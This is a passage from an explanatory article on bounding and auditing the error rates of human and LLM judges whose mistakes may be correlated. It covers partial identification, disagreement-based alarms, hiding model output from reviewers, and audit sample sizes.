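Their program allows for two explanations: that the label is right, and that the reviewers share a bias. It can request a new label instead of another review, which sometimes distinguishes between the two when more reviews cannot. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, the program reduced the expected cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked the two possibilities separately. The proof that it makes the best choices assumes that it is given accurate information about how reviewers behave with and without the bias. A law firm would probably need labelled cases to get that information.

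### A range instead of one value

Another response is to drop the independence assumption and work out which error rates remain possible. Economists call this partial identification, because the data narrow the answer to a range rather than a single value.

The original lawyer marked 73 of the 100 sentences that the model scored at 0.9 and 31 of the 100 it scored at 0.3. If the model is calibrated, the first group has 90 key sentences and 10 others, so at least 63 of the lawyer's 73 marks are on key sentences, and all 73 may be. The second group has 30 key sentences, so anywhere from 0 to 30 of the 31 marks may be on key sentences. Overall, the lawyer found between 63 and 103 of the 120 key sentences.

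In the best case, the judges missed 17 key sentences and wrongly marked 1 other sentence, an error rate of 9%. In the worst case, they missed 57 and wrongly marked 41 others, an error rate of 49%. Further assumptions narrow this range.

| Assumption about the lawyer | Possible error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 9% to 49% |
| In each group, at least as likely to mark a key sentence as any other | 9% to 37% |
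| Known from labelled cases to find at least 75% of key sentences | 9% to 22% |
| Errors independent of the model's probability | 16% |

The EM estimate therefore depends mostly on the assumption of conditional independence. The data alone are compatible with both a very good lawyer and one who does hardly better than a coin toss.

For the lawyer who copied every answer, the range shrinks to one value, the true error rate of 20%. That lawyer marked every sentence in the first group and none in the second, so the number of wrong marks in each can be determined exactly. For the lawyer who copied a quarter of the answers, the range is 10% to 46%, which includes both EM's 12% and the true 24.5%. The ranges also narrow as the model's probabilities approach 0 or 1.

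A second judge with known accuracy can replace the model. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) calls conditional independence generally untenable, and uses the known accuracy of an older test to work out which error rates are possible for a new one without assuming independence. In the last section, two lawyers agreed on 68 of 100 sentences. If the first is known to be right on 80, the second could be right on as few as 48, if they repeated all 20 of the first lawyer's mistakes, or as many as 88, if they repeated none. If their errors were independent, the second would be right on 80.

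Without a calibrated model or a judge of known accuracy, unlabelled answers may reveal almost nothing. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study the share of cases that are truly positive, such as toxic comments, when language models label the cases and their errors may depend on one another in any way. They prove that this share could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the models' answers might be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that positive cases receive at least as many "yes" answers as negative ones doesn't help, because both kinds could still receive equally many.

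Known limits on accuracy do help. Suppose a judge says "yes" to a share w of the cases, and labelled data show that the judge recognises at least a share a of the positive cases and b of the negative ones. The share of positive cases must then lie between

(w + b − 1)/b and w/a.

In Chen and colleagues' example, GPT-4 labelled 56.2% of 1,000 chatbot responses toxic. Expert labels indicated that it correctly labelled at least 75.5% of the toxic responses and 82.3% of the non-toxic ones. From these figures, the formula estimates that between 46.8% and 74.4% of the responses were toxic. The true share was 65.0%.

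They also found that the range was 28 points wide when three models' answers were stored under each model's name, but 48 points wide when only the number of "yes" votes for each response was stored. The count gave a wider range because it mixed GPT-4's answers with those of less accurate models. A firm should therefore record who made each mark, not just the total.

### Checks that need no answers

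Unlabelled marks can't prove that judges err independently, but they can sometimes show that an estimate is wrong. The simplest check is whether the estimated error rates reproduce the marks. This check detects the lawyer who copied every answer but misses the one who copied a quarter of them.

A model can also fail the check and still give good estimates. In simulations based on HIV tests, Okkaoglu and colleagues found that the independence model fitted the data poorly but gave unbiased estimates, presumably because the two tests that did not share errors detected over 99% of infections.

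Agreement between different models is not a reliable check either. *Latent Class Analysis*, a simulation study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, found that several models could agree on an unreliable estimate when the disease was rare and the models fitted poorly.

Counting disagreements provides a check that works however the judges' errors are related. When two lawyers disagree about whether a sentence is key, one of them is wrong. The two lawyers above disagreed on 32 of 100 sentences, so they made at least 32 errors between them, and at least one of them was wrong on 16 or more. If the firm requires an error rate of 10% or less, they can't both meet that standard.

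*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to more than two answers. The user sets a standard, such as being right on more than half of the cases for each true answer. The program goes through every way the cases could be divided among the true answers and checks whether all the judges could meet the standard. If no division allows this, it raises an alarm. The alarm is never false if the questions have right answers. But it does not identify the judge at fault, and it does not go off when all the judges agree on a wrong answer.

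The paper's example seems to be mistaken, though. GPT-4 and a group of people compared 25 pairs of chatbot replies, choosing the first reply, the second or a tie for each pair. The paper states that they can't both have been right more than half of the time for each true answer. But suppose the first reply was better in 7 pairs, the second was better in 13, and 5 were ties. The recorded choices are consistent with GPT-4 being right on 5, 10 and 5 of these, and the people on 4, 13 and 3, which is more than half in every case.

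### Hiding the model's output

A firm can prevent copying by recording the lawyer's mark before showing them the model's output. Yang and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a platform can ask reviewers one at a time without revealing earlier judgments.

The firm could check whether copying is a problem by hiding the model's output on a random half of the sentences. The lawyer who copied a quarter of the model's answers would choose the model's likelier answer on 65% of the sentences where the output was hidden and 74% of those where it was shown. The firm would need over 400 sentences in each half to detect this difference reliably.

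Given enough sentences, EM would recover this lawyer's unaided rates of 0.7 and 0.2 from the marks made without the model's output. At those rates the lawyer is wrong 26% of the time, compared with 24.5% when they can see the output. Seeing the output makes the lawyer slightly more accurate but makes the estimate of their accuracy much worse. The firm could get both the more accurate marks and the better estimate by letting the lawyer revise each first mark after seeing the output, and using only the first marks for EM.

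Hiding a model's output from a judge doesn't remove errors that come from hard cases or shared training. If the model learned from the marks of lawyers who share Ahn's wrong rule about remorse, it will probably repeat Ahn's mistakes even if Ahn never sees its answers.

### What a small audit can do

The most direct check is to have an expert establish the right answers to some of the sentences. *Latent Class Analysis* recommends collecting some true answers when the model fits poorly and the disease is rare. To estimate an error rate p to within d either way, with 95% confidence, the expert must label a random sample of about

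1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

sentences. For an error rate of 10% and a margin of 3 points, this is 3.84 × 0.09/0.0009, or about 384 sentences, the equivalent of 48 cases as long as Zhou's. A margin of 6 points would require about 96.

Estimating a whole confusion matrix takes a larger sample. If only a tenth of the sentences are key, a random sample of 384 contains about 38 key ones, so the estimated share of key sentences that the lawyer misses could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

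A language model's judgments can reduce the number of true labels needed to evaluate another model. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its judgments can reduce that number by more than half.

Ten labels are far too few to measure an error rate. Even if the lawyer was right on all ten, the true error rate could be as high as 26%. But if the expert chooses the sentences well, ten labels can still reveal a large mistake in an estimate or distinguish between two very different explanations of the same marks.

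| Question | Sentences to label | What ten labels can show |
|---|---|---|
| Is the lawyer who copied every answer really perfect? | Ten at random | An 89% chance of finding at least one error |
| The same question | Ten that the model put at 0.3 | A 97% chance of finding at least one error |
| Is a lawyer right 80% of the time, or 20% with the answers swapped? | Ten at random | Six or more right marks 97% of the time in the first case, and under 1% in the second |
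| Are two lawyers equally accurate, or is the first always right? | Ten on which they disagree | The first is right on all ten only 1 time in 1,024 if they are equally accurate |
| Do judges share errors when they all agree? | Ten on which they all agree | A 61% chance of finding an error if 9.1% are wrong, as in Kohli's panel |

The last two rows require different samples. Checking disputed sentences shows which judge is better, but it can't reveal an error that every judge shares, because that error appears only in sentences on which they agree. Neither sample is random, so the share of errors in either one is not the lawyer's overall error rate.

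If the main worry is that the model is overconfident, the firm may do better to spend the ten labels on calibrating it.

The firm should hide the lawyer's marks and the model's output from the auditor until the audit is finished, because an auditor who sees them may copy them. It should also choose an auditor with different training if it can, since one who learned the same rule about remorse as Ahn would confirm Ahn's mistakes. If a question has no single right answer, the audit measures only how often the lawyer agrees with the auditor.
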